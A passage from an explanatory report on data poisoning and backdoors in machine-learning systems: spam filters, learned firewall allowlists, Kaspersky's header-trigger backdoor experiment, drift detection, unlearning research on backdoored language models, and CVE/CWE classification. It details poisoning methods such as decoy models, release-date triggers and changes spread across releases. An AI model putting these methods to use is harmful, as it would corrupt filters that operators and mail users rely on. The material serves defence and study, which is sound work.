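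In the experiments, the attacker added poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class. The defender discarded more records than the attacker had added, but most of them were clean. On the Enron email collection, the attacker added about 124 messages to 4,137, and the spam filter's error rate rose from 3% to 24%. On a set of 25,000 film reviews, the attacker added 750 records, and the error rate rose from 12% to 29%.

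One of the five checks discards records that fit the trained model badly, which is close to a single round of TRIM. To attack this check, the attacker first chooses a "decoy", a model that makes many mistakes on new data but still fits the training data fairly well. The attacker then calculates which records would lead the operator to train something close to the decoy. The poison fits the resulting model, and the honest records that don't fit it look suspicious. TRIM might be vulnerable to the same idea, since it also judges records by how well they fit a model trained on them.

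Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which a stranger using the mail endpoint wouldn't know. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that didn't have to form sentences, so a reviewer might have noticed them. Sanitisation stopped every older attack the researchers tried, so it is still worth using against spammers who haven't designed their messages to get past it.

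The attacks also failed on one dataset, images of handwritten 1s and 7s, where 3% poison hardly changed the error rate. Earlier work by Steinhardt and others had shown that two of the checks were enough to prevent serious damage on this dataset at low poisoning rates. The digit set has about 13,000 images of 784 pixels each, and the two digits are easy to tell apart. Each email in the Enron set is described by more word counts than there are emails in the set, which gives an attacker many more ways to change the model with records that don't look unusual.

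### A firewall that learns from its visitors

The same problem affects software meant to validate input. A web application firewall sits in front of a website and blocks hostile requests. Some firewalls use an allowlist, which describes what each field may contain, much like the contract for the mail endpoint. The firewall blocks everything else. Writing allowlists by hand is slow, so some products learn them from live traffic. An attacker who can influence that traffic can then affect what the firewall accepts.

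*WAPP* (2026), a study from the Egyptian security company Cyshield and Coventry University's Egypt branch, measured how little poison this takes. The researchers trained an allowlist for the username field of a practice website on 990 clean records plus a few hostile ones. They assumed that the hostile requests had already got past the existing firewall and received a normal response. They then tried ten attacks on the field:

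| Poisoned share of the traffic | Approximate poisoned records | Attacks admitted, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 2 | 1.7 on average |
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 on average |
| 1% | 10 | 10 |

The study calls the result at 0.2% "degraded" and the result at 0.5% "broken". These labels come from a failure score,

F = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of test attacks that get through and b is the share of learned rules that admit at least one attack. A score above 0.10 counts as degraded and one above 0.40 as broken. For a single field, b is 1 as soon as any attack gets through, so two poisoned records give a score of about 0.29 and five give about 0.67.

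A few hostile records are enough because this version of the allowlist set no minimum frequency for allowed characters. If even one username contains a quotation mark, that character can be allowed, no matter how many other usernames lack it.

The study's defence uses seven signals of trust. It can ignore requests that the existing firewall flagged, requests that failed, and traffic that lasted less than 12 hours. It writes a rule for a page only after at least 50 requests have come from at least 50 addresses. It can also cap the number of records from each address. It allows a special character in a field only if the character appears in at least 90% of that field's values.

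The researchers tested the signals on a different dataset, which they generated themselves, with 1,080 clean records and 116 poisoned ones. They defined resilience as 1 − F:

| Method | Attacks admitted, out of 66 | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 23 | 53% |
| Kruegel and Vigna's request profiling, from 2003 | 19 | 62% |
| All seven signals | 6 | 90% |

Of the 116 poisoned records, 40 stayed in the training data, so the 90% isn't the share of poison the defence removed. The defence worked largely by limiting what the remaining records could change. The 90% frequency rule contributed most, and combined with the existing firewall's flags, it reached 91% without the other five signals. The cap on each address contributed nothing at the level of poisoning tested.

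The frequency rule is powerful because honest records increase the number of poisoned records an attacker needs. Suppose none of the 990 clean usernames contains a quotation mark. With no minimum frequency, one poisoned record might be enough. With a minimum of 90%, the attacker would have to supply 8,910. The researchers also simulated an attacker who spread his requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours to satisfy the other signals. The character he wanted never appeared in more than half the values, and the attack failed in all 20 tests.

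But the same rule blocks honest users. When the researchers applied their full default defence to the username field, it stopped every attack at poisoning rates of up to 10% but blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. In another test with 43 legitimate usernames, the 90% minimum blocked 28. Lowering the minimum to 10% blocked none of them and still stopped all 13 real attacks. But at that setting an attacker could get a new character accepted by adding only 110 poisoned records to the 990 clean ones, and the researchers didn't test the lower setting against poisoning.

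Results were worse for free text. In a field for customer comments, the unfiltered allowlist admitted three of ten attacks even without poison, because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks. The full defence blocked the attacks but also every legitimate comment in the test. A comma appeared in only 47% of normal comments and an exclamation mark in 20%, so the rule rejected "Great product, arrived on time!" A person can allow characters one at a time, though this means writing part of the allowlist by hand again. Allowing the full stop let a harmless comment through, while an attack that needed a slash stayed blocked.

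All of these tests used practice applications and traffic the researchers created. The clean requests in the test with 90% resilience contained no heavily punctuated free text, so the low rate of wrongly blocked requests, 4 of 180, may not hold for comments or email.

### Narrow fields, open text and ratings

Operators can screen a field well if its legitimate values fall within a narrow, known range, as with payment details. An attacker can still send false values within that range, but no single record can change the model much. Screening also works well on numerical data with a strong overall pattern when the attack aims to make every prediction worse, because poisoned records usually have to break the pattern to do much harm.

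Hostile records are much harder to catch in open text. People keep writing about new things, so legitimate messages often look unusual, and an attacker can choose from thousands of words that few other messages contain. Screening can still catch poison that affects a lot of mail, such as a dictionary email. It is weak against a message aimed at one future email or one trigger phrase, because the harm doesn't show up in the existing data.

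With ratings and "not spam" reports, the company can check which accounts sent them and when, and have reviewers independently label some of the same messages. If reviewers disagree with an account's reports much more often than usual, the company can stop training on all of that account's reports, including those nobody checked. A careful spammer would report honestly most of the time, which would make him harder to catch but would also require him to send many useful reports for each false one.

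## Whether a poisoned model can be caught before release or repaired afterwards

Some poison will get past any screening of records, but the operator can test the retrained model before customers depend on it. These tests measure the combined effect of all the records, so they can detect harm that isn't visible in any single record.

### Four checks before release

Bursztein recommends that every new abuse filter pass a test on a golden dataset, a curated mix of attacks and normal content. The errors this test can catch depend on the examples in the dataset. In the cut-off example, 300 false reports moved the mail company's cut-off from 5 to 5.5. If all the spam in its golden dataset scored 7 or more, the new filter would pass without an error. If the dataset included 50 spam messages scoring between 5 and 5.5, the filter would let all 50 through.

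He also advises comparing the new filter with the previous one, and suggests three ways to do it. One is backtesting, which runs the new filter on old mail. The company might use mail from two months ago, because complaints and closed accounts have since provided correct labels for much of it. But if the labels also include the spammer's false reports, the poisoned filter will look more accurate than the old one.

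A partial rollout, or A/B test, gives the new filter to perhaps 1% of customers and compares their experience with everyone else's. It shows how people react, but those customers suffer from any mistakes.

In a dark launch, the old and new filters score the same live messages, but only the old filter's verdict counts. The company can see where the two disagree without having correct labels. Suppose 3,000 of a day's million messages score between 5 and 5.5, and the old filter blocks them while the new one would let them through. A reviewer who read 50 of them would soon notice that most were spam. Someone has to read them because a better filter would also disagree with the old one.

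### Spam in a rival's name

Kaspersky, a Russian security company, tested checks like these by attacking its own mail filter. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on the company's research blog, Securelist, describes the attack on DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails while analysts write new rules and the system rescans the emails. DeepQuarantine uses the order of a message's technical headers and the contents of two of them, but not the message body. The two headers are Message-Id, an identifier whose format depends on the sender's mail program, and X-Mailer, which names that program.

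The training data come from live mail. When Kaspersky's main anti-spam engine scans a message for a customer who has agreed to share data, it forwards the headers and its verdict to a central store. The headers become a training example, with the verdict as its label.

An attacker can exploit this without breaking into any system. Suppose he wants DeepQuarantine to hold back a rival company's emails. He finds out what headers the rival's mail program produces, then sends Kaspersky's customers spam with similar headers and a known phishing link in the body. The engine detects the link and correctly labels the message as spam. But the link never reaches the training data, so DeepQuarantine learns to associate the rival's headers with spam. Paid reviewers wouldn't prevent this, because they would give the message the same label.

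The researchers added fake headers of this kind to clean data in three experiments, using up to 10% poison:

| Timestamp in the fake Message-Id | Poison needed to affect the victim's mail | Effect on precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the victim's domain and random characters | More than 5% | Almost none |
| The day of the model's release | 0.1% | Almost none |
| A year after the release | Not measured, since the trigger date lay in the future | None |

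The first attack, model skewing, at 5% of a training set of 100 million emails, would take 5 million emails, and according to Securelist, its monitoring would probably detect that many. The second attack, a backdoor that made the model treat the victim's mail as suspicious on release day, needed only 100,000 emails in a set of that size. That is 0.1%, the smallest share the researchers tried. An attacker could send them from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, so that the company couldn't group them by address.

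More poison made the backdoor less precise. At 1%, the model relied mostly on the timestamp and began to hold back mail from other companies whose identifiers also started with a timestamp. An attacker who used too much poison would therefore be easier to notice. The attacker would also have to know the release date, which is easy to guess if a company releases a new model on the first of every month.

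Testing in the third experiment showed nothing unusual, and Securelist concluded that neither an A/B test nor a trial with a small pilot group would help detect the poisoning. The experiment didn't establish how well the trigger would work a year later, by which time the company might have replaced the model several times. But if the company kept the poisoned records, each replacement could learn the trigger again.

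### Why the usual scores hardly moved

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and recall is the share of all spam that is flagged. Suppose a test set contains 40,000 spam messages, and the model flags 38,000 of them along with 400 legitimate messages. Precision is 38,000 / 38,400, or 98.96%, and recall is 95%. If poisoning makes the model also flag all 50 of the victim's messages, precision falls to 98.83% and recall stays the same. The company would see a change of only about a tenth of a percentage point, even though the victim has lost all its mail.

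Kaspersky's test data contained the same share of poison as the training data, also labelled as spam. A model that had learned from the poison to classify such records as spam would be scored as correct on them. An operator who sets aside part of the log for testing would automatically have the same problem.

A golden dataset that included the victim's real mail could have exposed the first attack. It could also have exposed the second if the messages carried the release date. But the company would have to include mail from every sender an attacker might target. Securelist also asks how long a fixed dataset would stay current as mail changes.

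### Measuring how far the scores moved

Comparing the old and new models' scores seemed more promising to Kaspersky. The researchers first tried standard statistical tests, but with so many messages even tiny changes were statistically significant, so the tests found differences between two models trained on clean data. Tests on smaller samples often found nothing, since the sample might not include any of the victim's mail.

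They then tried the Wasserstein distance. Imagine each model's scores on legitimate mail as a heap of earth spread along a line from 0 to 1. The distance is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting both how much earth has to move and how far. For two equally long lists of scores, this means sorting both lists and averaging the differences between matching positions:

W = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

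where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th lowest scores from the old and new models.

Suppose the old model gives ten legitimate messages scores of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10. A clean update raises each score by 0.01, so W is 0.01. A poisoned update leaves nine scores alone but raises the victim's message from 0.05 to 0.95. When each model's scores are sorted and compared position by position, five positions have risen by 0.01 and the top one by 0.85, so W is 0.90 / 10, or 0.09.

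On a real service, the hump would be tiny. If the victim sends one in every thousand legitimate messages, the same change gives a distance of only 0.0009, so the company has to know how much clean models usually differ. Kaspersky estimated this by bootstrapping. It drew many random samples from the predictions of models trained on clean data from different periods and measured the distances between them. If 95% of those distances were below 0.0004, for example, the company could investigate any new model above that figure and expect a false alarm on about one clean model in 20.

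The test showed significant differences for the skewed model and the model with the release-day trigger, and none for normal models. It missed the delayed attack because the legitimate mail in the test carried current dates and so didn't contain the trigger. Both models scored that mail in much the same way, so lowering the threshold wouldn't have helped.

The method has two other weaknesses. With a threshold of 0.0004, a victim that sent one in 10,000 messages would go unnoticed, because the distance would be only 0.00009. W also doesn't depend on which message received which score, so it could be zero if an update held back one company's mail and released the same amount of another's. The mail company could deal with both problems by averaging the change in score for each sender separately in a dark launch. The victim's average would rise by 0.90 however little mail it sent.

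For delayed triggers, Securelist recommends auditing the training data for possible backdoors and testing the model's resistance to them. The mail company could copy some ordinary messages, move their dates forward by a year and see whether the verdicts change. This would work for a date trigger, but only if the company thought to test dates, and it couldn't try every phrase an attacker might invent.

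### Going back and retraining

When a company discovers an attack, the quickest remedy is to restore an earlier model. OpenAI knew which version to restore after its sycophantic update because the fault had appeared with the latest release. But a company that discovers a delayed trigger may have trained a dozen versions since the poisoned data arrived, and has to work out which was the last clean one.

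Repair also requires finding the poisoned records, and provenance makes it possible to trace the others from the first one found. There is some evidence that this works better than judging records by their content. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a format for recording what AI agents store in memory, reports a test in which researchers planted 30 false entries in an agent's memory and tried seven ways to clean it. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how much poison it removed, how much useful material it kept and whether the poison came back. Deleting entries from untrusted sources did best, with 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to doing nothing. But deletion is enough there because an agent looks things up in its memory each time, whereas deleting a training record doesn't repair a model already trained on it.

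The company therefore has to retrain without the poisoned records, which works only if it finds enough of them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that retraining in general leaves unidentified poison in the data. In the simple word-weight filter, an attacker needed 31 false labels to get an invented phrase through. If he supplied 100 and the company finds 60, the other 40 are still enough. If it finds 80, the retrained filter, with 20 false labels left, gives his message about a 65% probability of being spam and blocks it.

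Retraining a filter like that might take minutes, but retraining a large language model could take weeks and cost millions of dollars, so researchers have looked for a way to avoid it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records, without retraining it from scratch. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, want to reserve the word for this, because many methods called unlearning only stop a model from giving particular answers. The distinction matters for a poisoned model because suppressing its response to the one trigger the company knows about may leave the rest of the damage in place.

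The most thorough test of unlearning on poison had discouraging results. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried eight methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, an early language model. They gave each method every poisoned record, which a real operator would seldom have, and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. In one experiment they poisoned 1,250 of 50,000 images to make the classifier worse in general:

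| Image classifier | Correct on test images |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 69.6% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |
| Trained further on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, a method in which one model teaches another | 84.2% |
| Last layers trained further on the clean images | 63.8% |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poisoned images | 10% |

With ten categories, guessing would achieve 10% accuracy. Further training on clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy, so it may be enough for a company whose model has become worse at everything. But this usually failed when the poison targeted particular inputs. Gradient ascent reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. No method matched retraining across all the attacks.

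Pawelczyk and colleagues also added faint random noise to some training records. The noise did no noticeable harm but left a measurable statistical trace in the model. A standard check, which uses a model's errors to infer whether it was trained on a given record, suggested that most of the methods had worked, but the trace was still detectable after each of them.

They propose two reasons for the failures and tested them on simpler models. Poisoned records move a model further than the same number of clean ones, so undoing their effect takes more work. Poisoned records also move the model in a direction in which clean records hardly move it. The invented phrase in the mail filter is an extreme case, because no amount of honest mail would change its weight of −2.2.

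Gradient ascent uses the poisoned records to adjust the weights so that the model becomes worse at giving the attacker's answer. This can go wrong because, as Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, each step lowers the score of the attacker's answer and raises the scores of all the others, but does not teach the model to ignore the trigger. In the mail filter, the phrase's weight would climb from −2.2 to zero, where the company should stop. If the company continued, the phrase would become a sign of spam. If the attacker had used a rival's product name as the trigger, the repair could then make the filter block the rival's mail.

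Chapagain and colleagues instead show the model each text with and without the trigger and penalise any difference between its two answers. In their tests on text classifiers, this reduced the trigger's influence more than earlier methods did. To use this method, the company has to know the trigger or reconstruct it.

When the trigger is known, some repairs work very well. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, gave a poisoned model extra training on about 2,000 examples containing the trigger. If θ stands for the model's weights before that training and θ′ for the weights after it, the repaired weights are

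θ − α(θ′ − θ),

where α sets the strength of the correction. The extra training shows which way the backdoor pushes the weights, and the subtraction pushes them back. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, this removed 99% of the backdoor and kept 96% of the accuracy on clean images.

However, a model can stop responding to the known trigger and still have the backdoor. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied three other defences to image classifiers until the original trigger worked no better than chance. They then searched for other patterns with the same effect and found some that worked more than 90% of the time. Adversarial inputs can also fool clean models, so they checked whether the new patterns changed the model's internal calculations in the same direction as the old trigger. The search requires access to the model's weights,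 so it would be much harder for a stranger using an endpoint.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in June 2026. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), they planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models and found that training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled other backdoors too. In one Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one for French. But a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" survived nearly every attempt to remove a different one. Training on clean text alone for the same 20 steps, roughly 84 million tokens, disabled none of the backdoors. The researchers suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and later remove them, which might also disable an attacker's, but developers couldn't be sure that this had worked on a trigger they didn't know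 about.

Unlearning can be quick. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes using gradient ascent to make a text-summarising model unlearn about 1,000 poisoned records, which took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics processor. Every ten steps, the system tests the model on 500 clean examples and restores the previous copy if quality has fallen below 95% of the original. This protects customers from a repair that makes the summaries worse, but it doesn't show that the poison is gone.

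Attackers can also target the repair. Some unlearning methods track their accumulated error and retrain from scratch when it gets too large. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack that adds records that produce unusually large errors when the operator deletes them. The operator then has to retrain far more often and loses the savings unlearning was supposed to bring.

### What the company must have kept

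All these remedies depend on things the company saved before it knew about the attack:

| To do this | The company must have kept |
|---|---|
| Restore an earlier filter | Its weights, with the matching code and settings |
| Choose a version from before the attack | A list of the records each version trained on |
| Find the attacker's other records | The account, time and route of every record |
| Retrain without them | The remaining records and their labels |
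| Check the repair | Test messages that outsiders couldn't influence |

Old versions of a model can help repair it even if nobody wants to put them back into service. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) take a copy of a language model saved before it saw the bad records, train that copy on them and measure how its weights change. They then subtract the change from the current model, which keeps most of what it has learned since. They expect the older copy to give a cleaner measurement because the bad records have already influenced the current model. The method was often better than others at removing false facts about well-known people and other unwanted material. It worked even with copies saved hundreds of billions of training tokens earlier. They didn't test it on backdoors. They recommend that developers also keep an index of when a model saw each piece of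 information.

Privacy rules or storage limits may have forced the company to delete the original requests. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) shows that the company may still be able to repair the model using a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption. This nearly eliminated backdoors in the paper's tests, with little loss of accuracy. But somebody has to know what the corruption looked like, which could be hard to find out without any records.

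Many operators can afford to save every version of a model. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. An operator that released a new version every five hours would produce about 1,750 versions a year, which would take up roughly 25 TB.

### Five hours between releases

Checking every version is harder than storing it. Cursor runs its automated test suites within its five-hour cycle, and an operator at that speed could also test each version against a golden dataset, run a backtest and do a one-hour dark launch. Computers can do most of this, but people would have little time to review the disagreements these checks turn up.

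A partial rollout could collect some reactions too. Jackson and colleagues say Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect the wait to grow as it takes on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. An hour is also too short to discover that accepted code has a security hole. OpenAI took two days to conclude that its update was a mistake. In those two days, a five-hour cycle would have produced nine more versions, each trained on reactions to the one before.

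More releases also mean more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of clean models, a company that releases monthly would get a false alarm about once every 20 months, while one that releases every five hours would get 88 a year. The second company could reduce this to about two a year by setting the threshold so that only 0.1% of clean models are flagged, but the test would then miss more of the small changes that a targeted attack produces.

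An attacker could also spread a change over many versions. If each one raised the mail filter's cut-off by 0.01, no comparison with the previous version would look alarming, yet the cut-off would move from 5 to 5.5 in 50 releases, or about ten days. The company should also compare each new filter with one from a month ago, though legitimate changes also add up over a month. Marshall and colleagues advise measuring the distribution of the training data every day and raising an alert when it shifts. On a five-hour cycle, the company could release four or five versions between measurements.

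Slower releases have drawbacks too. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) simulated a policy that tried out every retrained model in two stages and rolled back the bad ones. When retraining counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, dropping the trials and rollbacks gave better results on 11 of 13 data streams. The policy did worse than simply retraining even on a stream with deliberately corrupted inputs, for which they had designed the rollback. They studied ordinary change rather than attacks and counted every error equally, so a backdoor that affected a handful of people would hardly have shown up in their results. They also point out that a trial can compare accuracy only on records whose correct labels have arrived. A one-hour trial therefore can't measure accuracy if labels take a day.

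The 14-day hold that would give the mail company time to close abusive accounts wouldn't work for Cursor, which retrains too often. By the time Cursor could use a record, the model that produced it would be about 67 versions old, and Cursor trains this often to avoid learning from old versions.

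## Whether hostile input counts as a vulnerability, and who must fix it

So far the mail company has decided for itself how much checking and repair its filter needs. Once a flaw formally counts as a vulnerability, other people expect a fix and have established ways to press for one. Those procedures were developed for programming mistakes, and nobody disputes that they apply to one like vLLM's failure to check a tensor (CVE-2025-62164). They are harder to apply when a message breaks no rule and the filter misclassifies it.

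### What the label sets in motion

A newly reported vulnerability usually gets an identifier from an organisation authorised by the CVE Program. According to the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the identifier lets different parties be confident they are discussing the same flaw. An analyst then scores the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how easy it is to exploit and how much harm that would do. The finder normally tells the vendor privately and allows time for a fix before telling the public. The public record names the affected product, so customers know who should supply the fix.

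CVE identifiers affect which flaws get patched, even though an identifier is only a name and doesn't show which flaws to fix first, as a speaker pointed out at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026). *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that when US government rules tell agencies to patch known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with CVE identifiers. Many companies also rely on scanners that check each program's version against those identifiers. If a flaw has none, the people running the affected systems may never hear of it.

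Hostile input can easily meet the definition of a vulnerability that Spring and colleagues use, which covers any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The mail company's policy is to keep spam out of inboxes, and a well-disguised spam message violates it even if the code has no bugs. The definition doesn't settle who owns the flaw or what a fix would look like.

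### A note with no vendors and a score of zero

In March 2020, CERT/CC published a vulnerability note, VU#425163, about gradient descent, which is a training method rather than a product. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce its error, as the training rule for the word-weight filter did. CERT/CC warned that attackers who can influence the inputs to a neural network trained this way can make it commit arbitrary mistakes. Known attacks took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. An attacker could make a speech recogniser produce a transcript of his choosing, or wear specially made glasses to pass as someone else. Researchers had also made a Tesla on autopilot change lanes on a closed course by putting stickers on the road.

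The formal version of this claim is too strong if taken literally, because it describes a change smaller than "some arbitrary" ε that produces whatever label the attacker wants. In the two-feature spam filter, the message that scored 0.7 could get through only if each feature moved by more than 0.1, so limiting changes to 0.1 per feature would have stopped the attack. Gradient descent isn't clearly the cause, because the filter would fail in the same way if an engineer had chosen its weights by hand. The general warning is still sound, since the changes that fool real image models are often tiny.

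CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It advised operators to train and test their models with adversarial examples and to protect them with ordinary layers of defence. It considered adversarial training the only well-tested defence, but said that it offered no guarantee. Other proposed defences, which preprocess the data or hide the model's gradient, fail against an attacker who knows about them. Input checks are therefore unlikely to stop adversarial inputs, though checks for malformed requests still protect the serving code.

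The note has a base severity score of 0 because every field that feeds into the score is blank, not because anyone found the flaw harmless. A security team that sorted its work by score would still put the note last. CERT/CC regarded the note as generic and notified no vendors, so the vendor list is also empty and no company had the job of fixing the flaw.

### Scoring the same flaw

Spring and two of his three co-authors had helped write the note. In their paper, they asked what would happen if flaws like this received CVE identifiers, and they filled in the CVSS score that the note had left blank. CVSS analysts are supposed to assume a reasonable worst case, which could be a car crash for a training method used in many kinds of products. The score came out at 10.0, the maximum.

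The table compares their answers with two others. One is an illustrative score, using the same formula, for a spam message that evades the mail filter. The other is Microsoft's score for a 2025 flaw in Windows Hello, its biometric login system. Microsoft's score comes from GCVE's *CWE-1039*, a page in a public vulnerability database.

| Question | Gradient descent in general | One spam message | Windows Hello |
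|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | The network | The network | The device itself |
| How difficult is it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No | No | No |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No | No | No |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed component? | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | None | None | None |
| Loss of integrity | High | Low | High |
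| Loss of availability | High | None | None |
| Score | 10.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Spring and colleagues doubted that 10.0 was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was unsuited to such flaws. A score for a particular product is more useful, because the analyst knows what a wrong answer does in that product. It can also reflect the retraining loop. If false reports had corrupted the mail filter's verdicts for every customer, the analyst could rate the loss of integrity as high instead of low, which would raise the score from 5.3 to 7.5.

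### An algorithm, a model or a product

A CVE identifier for gradient descent itself would raise the problem of ownership, because nobody maintains it as a standard. MD5, an old method for computing short fingerprints of files, has both a CVE identifier and a standards body that publishes its specification.

Spring and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the CVE rules of 2020 supported a single identifier for the whole flaw. The rules required a single identifier when there was no secure way to use the affected method, and researchers knew of no secure way to use gradient descent. Decimal arithmetic on computers also produces errors that can lead to vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to handle them safely, so each program that fails to do so gets its own identifier.

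Several analysts at CERT/CC thought the flaw might fit better as a weakness, meaning a general type of mistake, such as writing outside reserved memory. Besides the lack of an owner, they were concerned that attackers can reach some models more easily than others. Many organisations also require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, which would be impossible if no fix existed. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

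They also considered giving CVE identifiers to trained models, using the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two popular object detectors. Advice about one detector can be specific, such as adding infrared cameras because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one. But every trained model in 2020 was open to attackers who knew its defences, so every new model would have come with an open CVE, which might have made researchers less willing to share their models. Some models would also have been replaced too soon for an identifier to be worthwhile.

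NVIDIA, a chip company that also publishes AI models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVE identifiers belong to the software that loads a model and exposes it to users. It reasons that adversarial inputs work on models in general, so an identifier for one model would only repeat a known fact. It compares the model to a database that correctly runs a hostile query because a careless application passed it on.

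This comparison is weaker for repairs, because a spam filter has to read a customer's text to judge it and can't set it apart as a database can. NVIDIA's argument works better for an assistant that can send mail, because the application around the model can ask for confirmation before sending anything.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because the damage is then in a particular set of weights that other people can identify and avoid. Even then, NVIDIA thinks checking where data and models came from would often work better. The CVE Program's AI working group also emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models, according to CVE Board minutes. The group had drafted guidance on when flaws such as prompt injection should get identifiers.

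Whether the problem lies in the model or the application hardly changes who has to fix it, because the mail company trained the model, runs the serving code and decided to learn from the "not spam" button. Its customers install nothing, so they have nothing to patch. A public identifier would mainly warn mail providers that the filter had a problem, which could help them decide how much to rely on it.

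### Why a patch may not settle it

Installing a patch for a missing bounds check closes the hole, but *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that fixes for models are usually partial and expensive. In one contest to make an image classifier harder to fool with altered images, the winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. The same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time.

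Retraining can also cost more than a vendor will pay. OpenAI once left a known bug in its GPT-3 model because it didn't think the bug justified retraining at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. A fix can even help a different attacker. In Lohn and Hoffman's example, a defence makes it harder to hide a tank in an image but easier to make one appear where there is none.

These costs vary a lot. The mail company can retrain its simple filter cheaply, so it has much less excuse for leaving the flaw in place than the developer of a huge language model.

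Lohn and Hoffman expect responsibility to shift from vendors to users and their security teams, and they want disclosures to include ways for users to reduce the risk. This is sensible for a phone owner who can turn off face unlocking, but less fair to the customers of a hosted endpoint. A mail provider can add a second filter, but it can't inspect the vendor's training data, limit the number of reports from each account or restore last month's model.

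They also recommend publishing more working demonstrations of attacks, partly because such attacks were then too unreliable to be very useful to criminals. That reason is much weaker now for image-labelling services, because the 2026 attacks on them needed so few queries.

A vendor normally tries to reproduce a reported flaw before fixing it, and this too is harder when the model keeps changing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) note that an attack or defence that works on one version of a frequently updated model may fail on the next. If a model were updated every five hours, a report that waited a week would concern a version about 34 updates old. The finder would need to record the exact request, the time and the model version, and the operator would need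 to have kept that version.

Testing the retraining loop on the live service also raises an ethical problem. To prove that false reports move the cut-off, a researcher would have to send some, which would make the filter worse for real customers. The company could avoid this by giving researchers a separate copy of the filter and its training process.

Musser and colleagues also describe deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability. Sunglasses make it harder for a system to recognise a face, but people have ordinary reasons to wear them. An honest newsletter writer might avoid the word "winner" to stay out of the spam folder, just as a spammer does. The model's answer is wrong only in the spammer's case, so an analyst can't identify an attack from the change to the input alone.

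The workshop participants still didn't think these differences justified a separate system for AI flaws. They recommended extending the existing one and training people to use it. Spring and Lohn helped organise the workshop, so its conclusions aren't fully independent of the two earlier papers.

### How the catalogues classify it now

MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general types of mistake. The closest entry for adversarial inputs is *CWE-1039*, which covers products that don't properly detect or handle inputs built to make an automated recogniser give the wrong answer. MITRE added it in 2018, revised much of it in April 2025, and updated its examples and links to other entries in April 2026. Analysts may apply it to real flaws only after careful review, because it is very general and has no more specific entries below it.

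MITRE's suggested mitigations include sanitising and transforming inputs before they reach the model. MITRE doesn't repeat CERT/CC's 2020 warning that preprocessing fails against an attacker who knows about it. An operator can reasonably use these measures against attackers who haven't prepared for them, but shouldn't count on them to stop those who have.

Analysts have seldom used the entry. In July 2026, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* showed six vulnerabilities that referred to it. One on GCVE's earlier list is a Cisco flaw in file-transfer inspection whose description doesn't mention machine learning. Another concerns AiDex, whose chatbot could reveal other users' credentials in response to a manipulated prompt. AiDex's developers fixed it in version 1.7. For the Windows Hello flaw, Microsoft listed the affected versions and issued a patch. The ordinary process can therefore handle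 hostile input when a vendor controls the product and everyone can see what a wrong answer puts at risk.

Poisoning is harder to place. In April 2026, MITRE introduced a category of weaknesses specific to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists four:

- poor handling of adversarial inputs (CWE-1039)
- failure to check what a generative model produces
- prompts that don't keep a user's input apart from the developer's instructions
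- unsafe settings for running a generative model

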